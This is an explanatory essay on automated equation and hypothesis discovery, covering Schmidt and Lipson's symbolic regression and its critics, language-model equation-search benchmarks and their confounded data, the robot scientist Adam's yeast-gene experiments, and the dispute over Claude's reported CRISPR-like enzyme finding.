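Many formulas, such as 4.56 and sin²(*x*) + cos²(*x*), stay constant for no interesting reason. In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2010) first rewarded formulas only for equalling zero on all the data, and the search quickly settled on solutions like *x* − *x*. When they added a test for formulas that simplify to zero, the search found more complicated ones that the test could not simplify. They then required formulas to be non-zero away from the data, and got ones like 1/(1 + *x*²), which become nearly zero when *x* is large. Such direct methods never found the equation of a circle in 20 one-hour trials.

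Their solution was to score how well a formula predicts the way two variables change together. If *x* and *y* are measured over time, the data give a ratio Δ*x*/Δ*y*, the change in *x* for each unit of change in *y*. A candidate formula *f* also implies such a ratio. For *f* to stay constant, the effect on *f* of the change in *x* must cancel the effect of the change in *y*, which happens when the ratio equals

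predicted ratio = −(∂*f*/∂*y*) / (∂*f*/∂*x*)

Here ∂*f*/∂*x* is how fast *f* changes when only *x* changes. The score averages the mismatch over all *N* measurements:

score = −(1/*N*) × Σ log(1 + |Δ*x*/Δ*y* − predicted ratio|)

The best possible score is 0. The logarithm limits the influence of moments when the ratio becomes huge. With this method, the search found the circle in all 20 trials, in under a minute each. (Schmidt and Lipson print the predicted ratio without its minus sign. Ruijter (2017), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Functions*, a bachelor's thesis that rebuilds the method, includes it.)

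For example, suppose a mass on a spring has an acceleration that is always −4 times its position *x*. If *x* is 0.6 and the velocity *v* is 1.6 at some moment, the acceleration is −2.4, and the measured ratio of the change in *x* to the change in *v* is 1.6/(−2.4), or −0.67. For a mass of 1, twice the energy is *v*² + 4*x*². Its derivative with respect to *v* is 2*v* = 3.2 and its derivative with respect to *x* is 8*x* = 4.8, so the predicted ratio is −3.2/4.8, which is also −0.67. The mismatch is zero, as it would be at every other moment.

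The wrong formula *v*² + *x*² predicts −3.2/1.2, or −2.67. The mismatch is 2, which contributes −log 3, or −1.10, to the average. Both derivatives of the constant 4.56 are zero, so their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and the constant makes no prediction. A nearly constant formula such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) doesn't contain *v*, so it predicts a ratio of 0. It contributes −0.51, so a formula no longer gets a perfect score for being almost constant.

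If the minus sign is dropped from the scoring formula, *v*² + 4*x*² fails and *v*² − 4*x*² gets the perfect score, even though the second quantity is not constant. It is twice the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from which physicists derive equations of motion.

### Does the score contain the physics?

Hillar and Sommer (2012) raised two main objections in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. They had submitted their criticism to *Science*, which had published the original paper, but the journal eventually rejected it.

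One objection applies to the version of the score that Schmidt and Lipson's *Supporting Online Material* (2009) gives for systems with more than two variables, such as the double pendulum. In this version, each derivative also includes the effect of the other variable changing at the same time, as estimated from the data. Hillar and Sommer proved that the predicted ratio then equals the measured one, whatever the formula. For the oscillator, the wrong formula *v*² + *x*² gives adjusted derivatives of 3.2 + 1.2 × (−0.67) = 2.4 for *v* and 1.2 + 3.2 × (−1.5) = −3.6 for *x*. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.67, which matches the measured ratio perfectly. On Schmidt and Lipson's own oscillator data, Hillar and Sommer found that this score was completely flat across formulas.

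A search cannot make progress on a flat score, so the program must have used something else. Hillar and Sommer think it used ordinary derivatives, because they recovered the correct energy formula from the same data that way. Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter also describes the method with ordinary derivatives. The published description therefore contains a serious error, but the error gives no reason to doubt that the program found the laws.

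The other objection is that the score "directly incorporates laws of physics". Hillar and Sommer show that the energy gets a perfect score because of Hamilton's equations, which relate a system's energy to its motion. If the sign in the score is reversed, the Lagrangian of a simple system gets a perfect score because of Newton's second law. They conclude that the claim to have used no prior knowledge of physics appears to be false.

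For the energy of a single oscillator, this claim is too strong. With the minus sign, the score only measures whether a formula stays constant. It would work equally well on a textbook model of fox and rabbit populations in which some combination of the two numbers stays constant, although Newton's laws have nothing to do with that model. Schmidt and Lipson did supply the idea that constant quantities are worth finding, which is very valuable in physics but doesn't specify how a spring behaves.

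The objection is much stronger for the Lagrangian. Someone who only wanted constant quantities would have no reason to reverse the sign, and according to the supplement, the researchers changed signs to vary the type of law they were looking for. The objection also applies somewhat to systems with several moving parts. The energy of two masses joined by springs stays constant if all the gains and losses add up to zero. A score that considers the position and velocity of one mass at a time requires the effects of those two variables to cancel by themselves. These effects do cancel, but only because each mass obeys Newton's second law.

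Hillar and Sommer had circulated an earlier version of their criticism in 2009, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and a bibliography of the field lists a rebuttal by Schmidt from that year. Schmidt and Lipson's *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results* still claims that the system had no prior knowledge of physics, geometry or kinematics.

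### What the variables, functions and data contributed

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that their choice of variables also guided the program. When they gave it only the pendulum's position, it returned the equation of a circle, because the end of a pendulum moves along one. When they added velocities, it found energy laws, and when they also added accelerations, it found equations of motion. They note that choosing the variables gives some control over the type of law the program finds. Anyone who supplies angles and angular velocities has already decided that the law will be simple in those quantities.

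They tested how the allowed functions affected the results by removing some. With sine and cosine available, the program found *ω*² − 19.6 cos *θ* for the pendulum, where *θ* is the angle and *ω* the angular velocity. Without cosine, it used a sine shifted by a quarter turn. Without either, it returned the polynomial *ω*² + 9.71*θ*² − 0.70*θ*⁴, which approximates the cosine formula for small angles. As the pendulum moves from hanging straight down to an angle of 40 degrees, the part that depends on *θ* rises by about 4.6 in both formulas. From hanging to upright, it rises by 39 in the cosine formula but only 27 in the polynomial. Without sine or cosine, the search could therefore find a formula that predicted small swings well, but not the actual law.

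The program's results also depended on the data. When the double pendulum swung chaotically at high energy, the program settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when gravity has little effect. Data from slow swings alone produced approximations for small angles. The program found the exact energy law only when the researchers combined the two kinds of data. The numbers in the formulas also came from measurements, since neither the score nor the primitives determine quantities such as the stiffness of a spring. The data therefore determined which formulas the program chose, but only within a space that the researchers had prepared.

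For each system, the program returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson made the final choice by hand. Their rule was to look for the point where a slightly longer formula suddenly becomes much more accurate. In all their experiments, the formula at that point was an exact law, which they could confirm because physicists already knew the laws. A preference for short formulas is also needed to favour the energy over its square, because both predict the same ratios and so get the same score. Ruijter shows that a formula of unlimited length can match every data point and every slope merely by memorising them.

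Some of the supplied knowledge came from earlier runs. Starting the double pendulum search with terms from the formulas found for simpler systems cut the time from 30–40 hours to 7–8. Reusing earlier results is a reasonable way to do science, but it makes the double pendulum result less independent of them than it looks.

Before crediting a search with a discovery, researchers should list everything that people gave it: the starting concepts, the variables, the primitives, the score (including any sign or setting that someone adjusted between runs), the rule for choosing among the results, and the names for those results. Where possible, they should then remove one item at a time and run the search again, as Schmidt and Lipson did with sine and cosine. If the law disappears when an item is removed, that item was part of the discovery. This is harder with a language model, because the list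 also includes any published formulas that the model can recall.

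## Equations found with language models: right predictions from wrong formulas

A language model trained on physics textbooks can reproduce a memorized formula while appearing to find it in the data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed this when testing their language-model search, LLM-SR. On formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the usual test set, LLM-SR reached low errors in fewer than 20 rounds. On problems the researchers had made up, its errors fell more gradually.

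A metal bar shows what the model and the data each contribute. When somebody stretches the bar, it pulls back. Engineers call the stretch, as a fraction of the bar's length, the strain, and they call the pull per unit of cross-section the stress. Asked how stress depends on strain and temperature, a language model might write this skeleton:

```python
def stress(strain, T, params):
    return params[0] * strain * (1 - params[1] * (T - 273))
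```

`T` is the temperature in kelvin, and 273 is roughly the freezing point of water. The language model supplied the equation's form, in which the bar pulls back in proportion to the stretch and heat softens it. The data determine only the two numbers in `params`. If the form comes from a textbook, a good fit shows only that a known law suits this bar, though that may be all an engineer wants.

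### Problems that no textbook contains

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built a set of 239 problems to separate discovery from recall. For 111 of them, they took Feynman's formulas and solved them for a different variable. The energy of an oscillator, for example, is

*E* = ¼ *m* (*ω*² + *ω*₀²) *x*²

and the new problem is to find the mass that would store a given energy:

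*m* = 4*E* / ((*ω*² + *ω*₀²) *x*²)

The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In one chemistry problem, the equation for the reaction rate contains the textbook term −*kA*², where *A* is the concentration, and an invented term in sin(√*A*). The researchers used GPT-4o to propose both kinds of term and to judge whether the resulting equation was new. They then generated data from each equation, and two experts checked that the equations and data looked plausible.

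Without any data, GPT-4o-mini guessed the right form for 7% of the rearranged formulas and for only two of the invented ones, so models of the time could find few of the formulas by recall alone. Stronger models may remember more, and *A-SR* (2026), which introduces another equation search, warns that rearranged formulas can keep recognisable pieces. A language model wrote the invented terms, so another language model may guess them more easily than a chemist would.

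Even with data, the best search in the original tests found the right form for only 31.5% of the rearranged formulas. Predictions were often much better than the formulas behind them. PySR, which does not use a language model, was tested on 25 problems about stretched materials. Its predictions were within 10% of the true value at every test point on 17 problems, but it found the right form for none of the 25. LLM-SR predicted as accurately on 22 problems and found the right form for five.

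### When two formulas count as the same

*Symbolic accuracy* is the share of problems on which a search recovers the true formula. It is hard to measure because a formula can have many equivalent forms, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) and *ab* + *ac*. *ERBench* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas, so algebra software will miss some correct ones. LLM-SRBench instead uses GPT-4o to judge equivalence. Two of the researchers checked 130 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 123 (94.6%).

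*FunctionEvolve* (Xia, Zhu and Yan, 2026) used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people settled their disagreements. In an audit of 500 comparisons, the two models disagreed on 24. Measured against the final verdicts, GPT-5.2 was right in 96.4% of cases and Opus in 98.6%. Both figures count the 476 verdicts the models agreed on as correct, so the true error rates could be higher if nobody also reviewed those by hand.

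The judges tended to make different mistakes. GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected a correct formula because its fractions had a common denominator, unlike those in the true formula. Opus sometimes accepted *v*^*c* where the true formula had |*v*|^*c*, although the two differ when the velocity *v* is negative.

The judges also ignore the fitted constants. A formula counts as correct if some choice of its constants would turn it into the true one. A formula with an unnecessary extra term can therefore pass, because that term's coefficient could be zero.

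### 72 true formulas and 113 good predictions

FunctionEvolve, Xia and colleagues' search method, first prompts a language model to list known formulas from the field and write 20 starting formulas. It stores each formula as a tree. For the metal bar, the top of the tree is a multiplication, and the softening factor is on one of its branches. In each round, the model picks five formulas to improve. Fixed rules add or remove branches, and the model proposes 20 further edits to each formula. An optimiser then fits the constants. The search runs for up to 30 rounds.

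With Claude Opus 4.6 as its language model, FunctionEvolve ranked the true formula first on 72 of 129 synthetic problems and among its 50 best fits on 107. The set has gained one problem since the original paper.

The predictions were better. On 113 problems, the first-choice formula was within 10% of the true value at every test point. Even the true formulas pass this test on only 120 problems, because it measures each error as a percentage of the true value, and a rounding error can be a large percentage of a value close to zero.

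On at least 41 problems, FunctionEvolve's first choice passed the test but had the wrong form. Errors of a few per cent in judging the formulas' form are too small to explain this gap. The gap also remains in an out-of-distribution test. Outside the range of the search data, 105 first-choice formulas stayed within 1% at every point, but at least 33 of those had the wrong form. Shojaee and colleagues found that searches with higher symbolic accuracy also tend to extrapolate better. This is useful for comparing searches, but a single formula can extrapolate well and still be wrong.

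Much of FunctionEvolve's success depends on its optimiser, which directly calculates the constants that only multiply a term and searches for the rest, such as exponents. If a formula has the correct form but badly fitted constants, it looks wrong and FunctionEvolve may discard it. When Xia and colleagues substituted a standard optimiser, the count of 107 true formulas fell to 53, and the count of 72 fell to 22.

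Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports a symbolic accuracy of 10–13% for its system, while FunctionEvolve's first choices reached 56% on the same 129 problems, but the two evaluations used different language models and different judges.

FunctionEvolve did even better on 120 textbook physics formulas, most of them Feynman's, recovering every one as its first choice. But many of the correct formulas were already among the starting formulas, before the search had changed anything. At that stage the language model had information such as the variables' names and units, but no feedback on how well any formula fitted, so it most likely reproduced these formulas from its training data.

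Correct formulas could also appear early without recall, because units alone almost force the energy of a moving object to be a number times *mv*², and short formulas are easier to find by luck. On the synthetic problems, however, a much smaller share of the correct formulas appeared that early, as expected if recall explains the difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls equation discovery by language models "far from solved", partly because it is hard to tell whether a model discovered a famous equation or remembered it. The result of 72 out of 129 is therefore better evidence than the 120 out of 120 of what FunctionEvolve could do with an unknown law.

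### What the language model contributes

Even success on an invented formula doesn't necessarily come from scientific knowledge. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried the same 129 problems with a fixed list of building blocks, such as powers, exponentials, sines and products of variables. For a problem with two variables, the list has 30 entries. A simple program starts with the plain variables and adds whichever entry improves the fit most, up to five times. The program is not given the meanings of the variables or the scientific field of the problem.

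On 77.7% of the problems, this program's predictions were within 1% of the true value at more than 95% of the test points, but it recovered the true form of the equation on 19.8%. When a language model supplied the building blocks instead, the figures were 49.8% and 8.1%. Hiding the meaning of the variables from the model lowered them to 41.1% and 2.7%, so the scientific context helped.

But adding the model's suggestions to the fixed list made almost no difference. They helped only when the researchers cut the list down to powers and products. The share of problems with accurate predictions then rose from 27.5% to 58.1%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a high score on these problems does not by itself show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge.

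FunctionEvolve's results suggest that language models help find equations. Without a language model, its first choice was the true formula on 16 problems instead of 72. The number of first choices that passed the 10% test fell much less, from 113 to 78. In that system, the language model helped more with finding the right form than with predicting well. Running FunctionEvolve with the variable names hidden would show how much of this help depends on scientific knowledge.

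### A bar that gets hotter as it stretches

FunctionEvolve did worst on the materials problems, where its first choice was the true formula on only six of 25. Xia and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the data. In the benchmark, strain rises from 0 to 0.6 in even steps, and temperature rises from 273 to 573 kelvin alongside it. Every measurement with more strain is therefore also hotter, and to within 0.00005 of a degree,

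*T* = 273 + 500 × strain

Suppose that heat softens the bar, as in the Python skeleton, with constants of 100 and 0.001:

**Heat law:** stress = 100 × strain × (1 − 0.001 × (*T* − 273))

In these data, *T* − 273 is always 500 times the strain. Substituting this into the heat law gives a formula without temperature:

**Stretch law:** stress = 100 × strain × (1 − 0.5 × strain)

According to the heat law, a hot bar resists less. According to the stretch law, temperature makes no difference, and the bar resists less and less the further it stretches. The two agree on every measurement in the benchmark's range and disagree as soon as somebody changes temperature and strain separately:

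| Strain | Temperature (K) | Heat law | Stretch law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 373 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 473 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 573 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 473 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 773 | 10 | 18 |

The last row shows how the mistake could do harm. An engineer who trusted the stretch law for a part near a furnace would expect almost twice the part's actual resistance.

More measurements of the same kind would not help distinguish the right formulas from the wrong ones, and the benchmark's out-of-distribution test doesn't either. It uses the hottest tenth of the measurements, but the material was also stretched the most in these, so they lie on the same line as the rest. All 25 of FunctionEvolve's first-choice formulas were within 0.1% of the true value at every one of these points, although only six had the right form. On the ordinary test data, their typical error was slightly smaller than that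 of the true formulas.

To tell the two laws apart, a researcher could stretch the bar to a strain of 0.2, hold it there and warm it from 373 to 473 kelvin. The heat law predicts that the stress will fall from 18 to 16, and the stretch law predicts that it will stay at 18. The bar has to be stretched for this test because both laws give zero stress for an unstretched bar. Some of the benchmark's formulas also contain a term that depends on temperature alone, and heating an unstretched bar would reveal that term.

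FunctionEvolve still had the true form among its 50 best fits on 15 of the 25 materials problems, compared with three without a language model. Because the measurements cannot distinguish the heat law from the stretch law, the difference probably comes from the language model's associations with metal and heat. Those associations are useful, but they make the 15 successes weak evidence of discovery from data.

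Some of the materials formulas have a second problem. Eight of them contain a factor of the form exp(−*c*/*T*), which scientists use for processes that speed up with heat. In one formula, *c* is 5.9485, and the factor rises only from 0.978 to 0.989 over the temperatures in the search data. Replacing the factor with a constant 0.984 would give an error of about 0.5%. A search can therefore drop the factor and adjust the coefficient in front to compensate.

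Heating the bar at a fixed strain would hardly help to detect the factor here, because it barely changes. Cooling the bar to 30 kelvin would lower the factor to 0.82, a change that is much easier to detect. Whether such a factor can be identified also depends on its constant, *c*. If *c* were 3,000, the factor would grow more than 200-fold over the temperatures in the search data, and no fixed number could replace it.

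Related variables may also explain some of the 12 failures outside the materials problems, in which the true formula was not among FunctionEvolve's 50 best fits. In one of these, a chemical reaction, a straight line in time accounted for 99.9% of the variation in concentration. A term in time could then fit almost as well as a term in concentration. Repeating the reaction with a different starting concentration would help to distinguish the two. In other failures the variables were almost unrelated, so the search itself must also miss some formulas. Related variables can similarly make parameters unidentifiable in models of how people and animals choose.

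Choosing temperature and strain independently would easily fix the benchmark. Real experiments often do this. For example, Shojaee and colleagues also tested LLM-SR on measurements from aluminium samples stretched at six temperatures. Yet *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026), published four months after the FunctionEvolve audit, still uses all 25 materials problems. A newer benchmark, *SysBio-SR* (2026), covers 198 models from systems biology and lists the reactions in each, so researchers can score the mechanism separately from the predictions.

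### What noise does

The synthetic data contain no measurement error. When Xia and colleagues added some, FunctionEvolve found far fewer true formulas:

| Noise | True formula in the top 50 | True formula as first choice | First choice within 10% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 72 | 113 |
| 1% | 54 | 24 | 39 |
| 5% | 40 | 13 | 23 |

Without noise, the true formula fits almost perfectly, and another formula can rank above it only if its predictions are nearly identical. When the measurements are noisy, even the true formula misses most of them slightly. A formula with an extra term can fit some of those random errors and score better, so a search that ranks by fit will place it above the true one.

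Noise also hides small effects. Replacing exp(−5.9485/*T*) with a constant causes an error of 0.5%, which is smaller than the typical error of a single measurement with 1% noise. Averaging over thousands of measurements could reveal it, but only if no other part of the formula can adjust to compensate.

The results with noise are probably a better guide to real research than the headline figures. Even 5% noise is small compared with the noise in the Vancouver ball drops.

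### Choosing from a shortlist

On clean data, FunctionEvolve often found the true formula but ranked another one first. Offering several candidates can help, but how much depends on how the search picks them. The five best-fitting formulas included the true one on 89 problems, and the ten best-fitting included it on 95. Five candidates chosen to balance fit and simplicity included it on 102.

The rule behind the last figure keeps a formula if no other formula is at least as good on both fit and simplicity and better on one of them. Simplicity depends on the size of the formula's tree and the number of operations, constants and special functions. If too few formulas pass to fill the shortlist, the rule applies the same test to the rest. Two other ways of weighing fit against simplicity gave 101 and 97.

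Preferring short formulas helps because many wrong first choices are long approximations of a short one. Between 0 and 0.5, for example, *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 differs from sin *x* by less than 0.000002. Fit alone barely separates the two over this range, but a preference for short formulas correctly selects the sine.

For the metal bar, however, the same preference for simplicity would select the wrong formula, because the stretch law fits as well as the heat law and has one variable fewer. Simplicity is a good guide when the true law is short and its rivals are long, but nobody knows beforehand whether that is the case. Someone also still has to decide which of the five shortlisted formulas to believe.

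In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes the equations, decides which ones to keep, or only controls the search, for example by choosing the variables and operators. They recommend limiting the model to controlling the search and using fixed numerical measures to select the equations. This prevents a model from keeping an equation just because it sounds plausible. But it can't help choose between the heat law and the stretch law, because their numbers are the same.

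In such a case, it is sensible to report both. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) describes a system that returns a ranked set of equations with warnings. One of its checks measures how quickly the fit worsens as a constant changes, and flags the constant if the fit hardly changes. If a formula contained both kinds of softening, one from heat and one from stretching, someone could strengthen one and weaken the other without changing any prediction, and the check should flag this.

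The check would not flag the heat law or the stretch law on its own, because each has well-determined constants. For competing equations like these, the system refits its equations many times on resampled data to test whether the same one consistently comes out best. Which of these two laws came out best would depend on chance.

### A law of galaxies that nobody could confirm

Astronomers have faced the same kind of choice with real data. In many galaxies, stars and gas move as if more matter were pulling on them than telescopes can see. The radial acceleration relation connects the acceleration the visible matter should cause with the acceleration astronomers infer from the motions. It is so regular that some researchers see it as a new law of nature and as support for Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), a theory that changes the laws of motion or gravity instead of adding invisible matter.

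Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, looked for the relation's formula with a program that searches systematically through possible formulas rather than relying on good guesses. The formulas that best balanced accuracy and simplicity were not those of MOND, but this does not necessarily count against the theory.

To check whether their search could have found MOND, the researchers first generated artificial data in which MOND was true. They concluded that the search would not be expected to recover the MOND formula from such data, so its failure to find MOND in the real data was not evidence against the theory. They also concluded that the real measurements could neither demonstrate nor rule out a law of this kind, because they cover too narrow a range of accelerations and have large uncertainties.

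The same check would have exposed the fault in the materials problems. Given artificial data generated from the heat law, with temperature and strain rising together, the search would have returned the stretch law at least some of the time. For the galaxies, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) concludes that only better measurements can show whether the relation supports MOND.

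## The robot scientist Adam: hypotheses tested in a laboratory

Biologists can test a hypothesis about a yeast gene by deleting the gene and watching how the yeast grows. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth and Cambridge described in 2009, automated experiments of this kind. Its software proposed which genes might be responsible for certain enzymes, chose experiments to test the proposals and analysed the results. Robot arms, incubators and plate readers did the laboratory work, while a technician restocked supplies and dealt with faults.

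An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and the gene that encodes it holds the instructions for making it. Some reactions clearly take place in baker's yeast, but nobody knows which genes encode the enzymes responsible. King and colleagues call these "orphan enzymes", and Adam's task was to find their genes.

### Yeast chemistry as a logic program

Adam's knowledge of yeast was a program in Prolog, a language for writing facts and rules. It covered about 1,200 likely genes and 800 chemical substances. A much simplified version of one corner of it might look like this:

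```prolog
makes(transaminase, ketoadipate, aminoadipate).

available(X) :- in_medium(X).
available(Y) :- makes(Enzyme, X, Y), present(Enzyme), available(X).
```

The first line states the fact that an enzyme called a transaminase turns ketoadipate into aminoadipate, which yeast needs to make lysine, a building block of proteins. The other two lines are rules, in which `:-` means "if". A substance is available if it is in the growth medium, or if an enzyme that is present can make it from another available substance. Without the transaminase, the program can derive that aminoadipate is available only if somebody adds it to the medium.

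People wrote this program rather than having Adam learn it from data. According to the University of Cambridge, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model of yeast and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam contributed possible extra facts, each linking a gene to an enzyme.

The *Supporting Online Material* that accompanied the 2009 results explains how the software formed its hypotheses. The software listed the reactions with no known yeast gene and kept those whose removal would break the chain from nutrients to something the yeast needs. For each reaction, it looked up genes in other organisms that encode the class of enzyme required, then searched for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Similar genes often descend from a common ancestor and still do the same job, so a closely matching yeast gene is a sensible guess for the missing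 one. Philosophers use the term abduction for this kind of reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

The procedure produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and Adam tested all of them.

### From a missing enzyme to a growth curve

Three of the hypotheses were about 2-aminoadipate transaminase, the enzyme in the Prolog example. Biologists have studied it since the 1950s, partly because fungi use it to make lysine and animals do not, so a drug that blocked it might kill a fungus without harming the patient. By the 1960s they knew that yeast has at least two forms of the enzyme, but four decades later it was still unclear which genes encode them.

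Adam's database held only one gene labelled with this enzyme, and it came from a rat. Three yeast genes resembled it. The closest match was YER152C, which had no known function.

If YER152C encodes the transaminase, yeast without the gene should be short of aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate, or a substance close to it in the same chain of reactions, should then affect this yeast differently from normal yeast. Adam had three suitable supplements in stock: aminoadipate, lysine and saccharopine.

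The robot took a yeast strain without YER152C from a freezer and grew it alongside normal yeast, each with and without a supplement. The four combinations, repeated 24 times each, filled a plate of 96 small wells, arranged so that a warm corner or a dry edge would not favour any one combination. Plate readers measured the cloudiness of each well at least every half hour for up to five days. The software joined the readings into growth curves and extracted features such as the delay before growth and the maximum growth rate.

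The hypothesis predicts that lysine will speed up the growth of the deletion strain more than that of normal yeast. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lysine speeds up normal yeast by 2% and the deletion strain by 10%. The gap between those two effects would support the hypothesis. Slow growth in the deletion strain would not be enough, because losing a gene can slow yeast down for many reasons. A benefit from lysine would not be enough either, because lysine might help any yeast.

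The software checked for a gap by training decision trees to tell the two strains' responses apart. For YER152C, the trees were right 74% of the time with the most revealing of the three supplements. When the software shuffled the labels at random, the trees did at least as well about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence, especially as one of 20 tests, but large effects were unlikely because biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss obviously affects growth. Also, 14 of the 20 genes Adam tested have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast's DNA, which may partly take over when the tested gene is missing.

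### Which hypotheses held up

For 18 of the 20 hypotheses, the probability of such a result by chance was below 5%. If deleting the genes had made no difference, about one of the 20 would have passed that threshold. But the shuffled labels don't show how often deleting an unrelated gene would pass the same test. Measuring that would require repeating the experiment on genes picked at random.

King and colleagues then searched the scientific literature and found good evidence that six of the hypotheses were already known to be true. Adam had wrongly treated those enzymes as orphans because its database, which the team had frozen in October 2006, was incomplete. One of the six was YGL202W, another of the three candidates for the transaminase. Other researchers had shown in 1998 that its protein has the right activity. The team counts the six as a positive control, since Adam reached the right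 answers without having them in its database. That is fair as a test of the method, but nearly a third of the supposed discoveries were not new.

Five of those six were among the 18 hypotheses that passed. Another of the 18 is probably wrong. The remaining 12 are the ones the team reported as confirmed and without earlier evidence.

Growth is only indirect evidence about an enzyme, so the researchers also tested the three transaminase genes by hand. They purified the protein each gene encodes and mixed it with aminoadipate and a second ingredient. A transaminase should turn these into products that include glutamate. A further enzyme broke the glutamate down and released a substance that absorbs ultraviolet light, so the researchers could follow the reaction with a light meter. For comparison, they ran the same test without protein and with the protein of an unrelated gene. The results supported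 all three hypotheses.

They also deleted the genes in pairs. Yeast lacking both YGL202W and YJL060W, the third candidate, died. Yeast lacking both YGL202W and YER152C responded more strongly to the supplement than yeast lacking either gene alone, as expected if both genes do the same job. Deleting YER152C in addition to YJL060W made little further difference. The team concluded that YJL060W encodes a form of the transaminase and that YER152C "probably" does.

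Each of the single-deletion strains could still grow, so an antifungal drug that blocked only one form of the enzyme might have very little effect on a fungus with similar genes.

The direct tests covered three of the 20 hypotheses, and one of those three was already known. So two of the 12 new results are supported by tests on purified proteins, and the other ten are supported only by growth curves.

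### What a growth experiment cannot exclude

The strength of Adam's statistical evidence was a poor guide to which hypotheses were right:

| Gene | Proposed enzyme | Probability by chance | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCY1 | Glutaminase | Below 0.0001 | Another known function may explain the result |
| YGL202W | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | Below 0.0001 | Known before; purified protein works |
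| YJL060W | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | 0.008 | Purified protein works |
| YER152C | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | 0.033 | Purified protein works |
| MEU1 | Purine-nucleoside phosphorylase | 0.14 | Known before |

Adam was probably wrong about the gene BCY1. It proposed that BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, and correctly predicted that 11 supplements would affect yeast without the gene differently from normal yeast. But other researchers had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a switch that controls many other enzymes. Removing the gene could therefore change how yeast responds to all those supplements, even if BCY1 has nothing to do with glutamine.

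Adam could not have considered this explanation, because its model of yeast included reactions but not how they are regulated. More repeats of the experiment would only have made the probability smaller. The effect of deleting a gene is good evidence that the gene influences growth, but several mechanisms may produce the same influence, just as the heat law and the stretch law produced the same stresses. Here, too, a different experiment would help. Researchers could purify the BCY1 protein and test whether it breaks down glutamine in a test tube, where there are no other enzymes for it to regulate. King and colleagues point out that the protein may both break down glutamine and regulate other enzymes.

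The hypothesis about MEU1, by contrast, was right, but the growth data were too weak to support it. A laboratory that discarded every hypothesis with a p-value above 5% would have missed it.

### A DNA pattern with no known function

Adam's hypotheses were narrow enough that each came with a prediction, unlike many of the hypotheses that language models now produce. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) that its AI model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. A row of evenly spaced DNA repeats lies next to the gene for the enzyme. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has a row of repeats, and an odd repeat pattern first drew attention to the system.

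*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, agents went through about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

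Anthropic's scientists then found that the virus transcribes the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The function was still unknown in early October, and Anthropic still described it as unknown in a version of its announcement updated on 28 October.

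Nobody can run the hypothesis and compare its output with data, so it is not a learned program. It still shows how much work can remain before a laboratory test like Adam's is possible. Somebody would have to say what the system does for the virus, and therefore what should change when the enzyme, the partner gene or the repeats are missing. A test with purified enzyme and the short RNAs could come sooner, and would at least show whether the enzyme copies the RNAs.

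Several biologists objected to the word "discovery" for this reason. One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

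### Who had the idea

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on such systems at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work from Copenhagen. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026) reports that Mestre dates that work to 2022. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre had also used Claude heavily and kept drafts of a dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account.

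Mestre wondered whether Claude had learned from those conversations, but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and said there was no way to prove it. Mestre thought it more likely that people had contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the biology team has no access to them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

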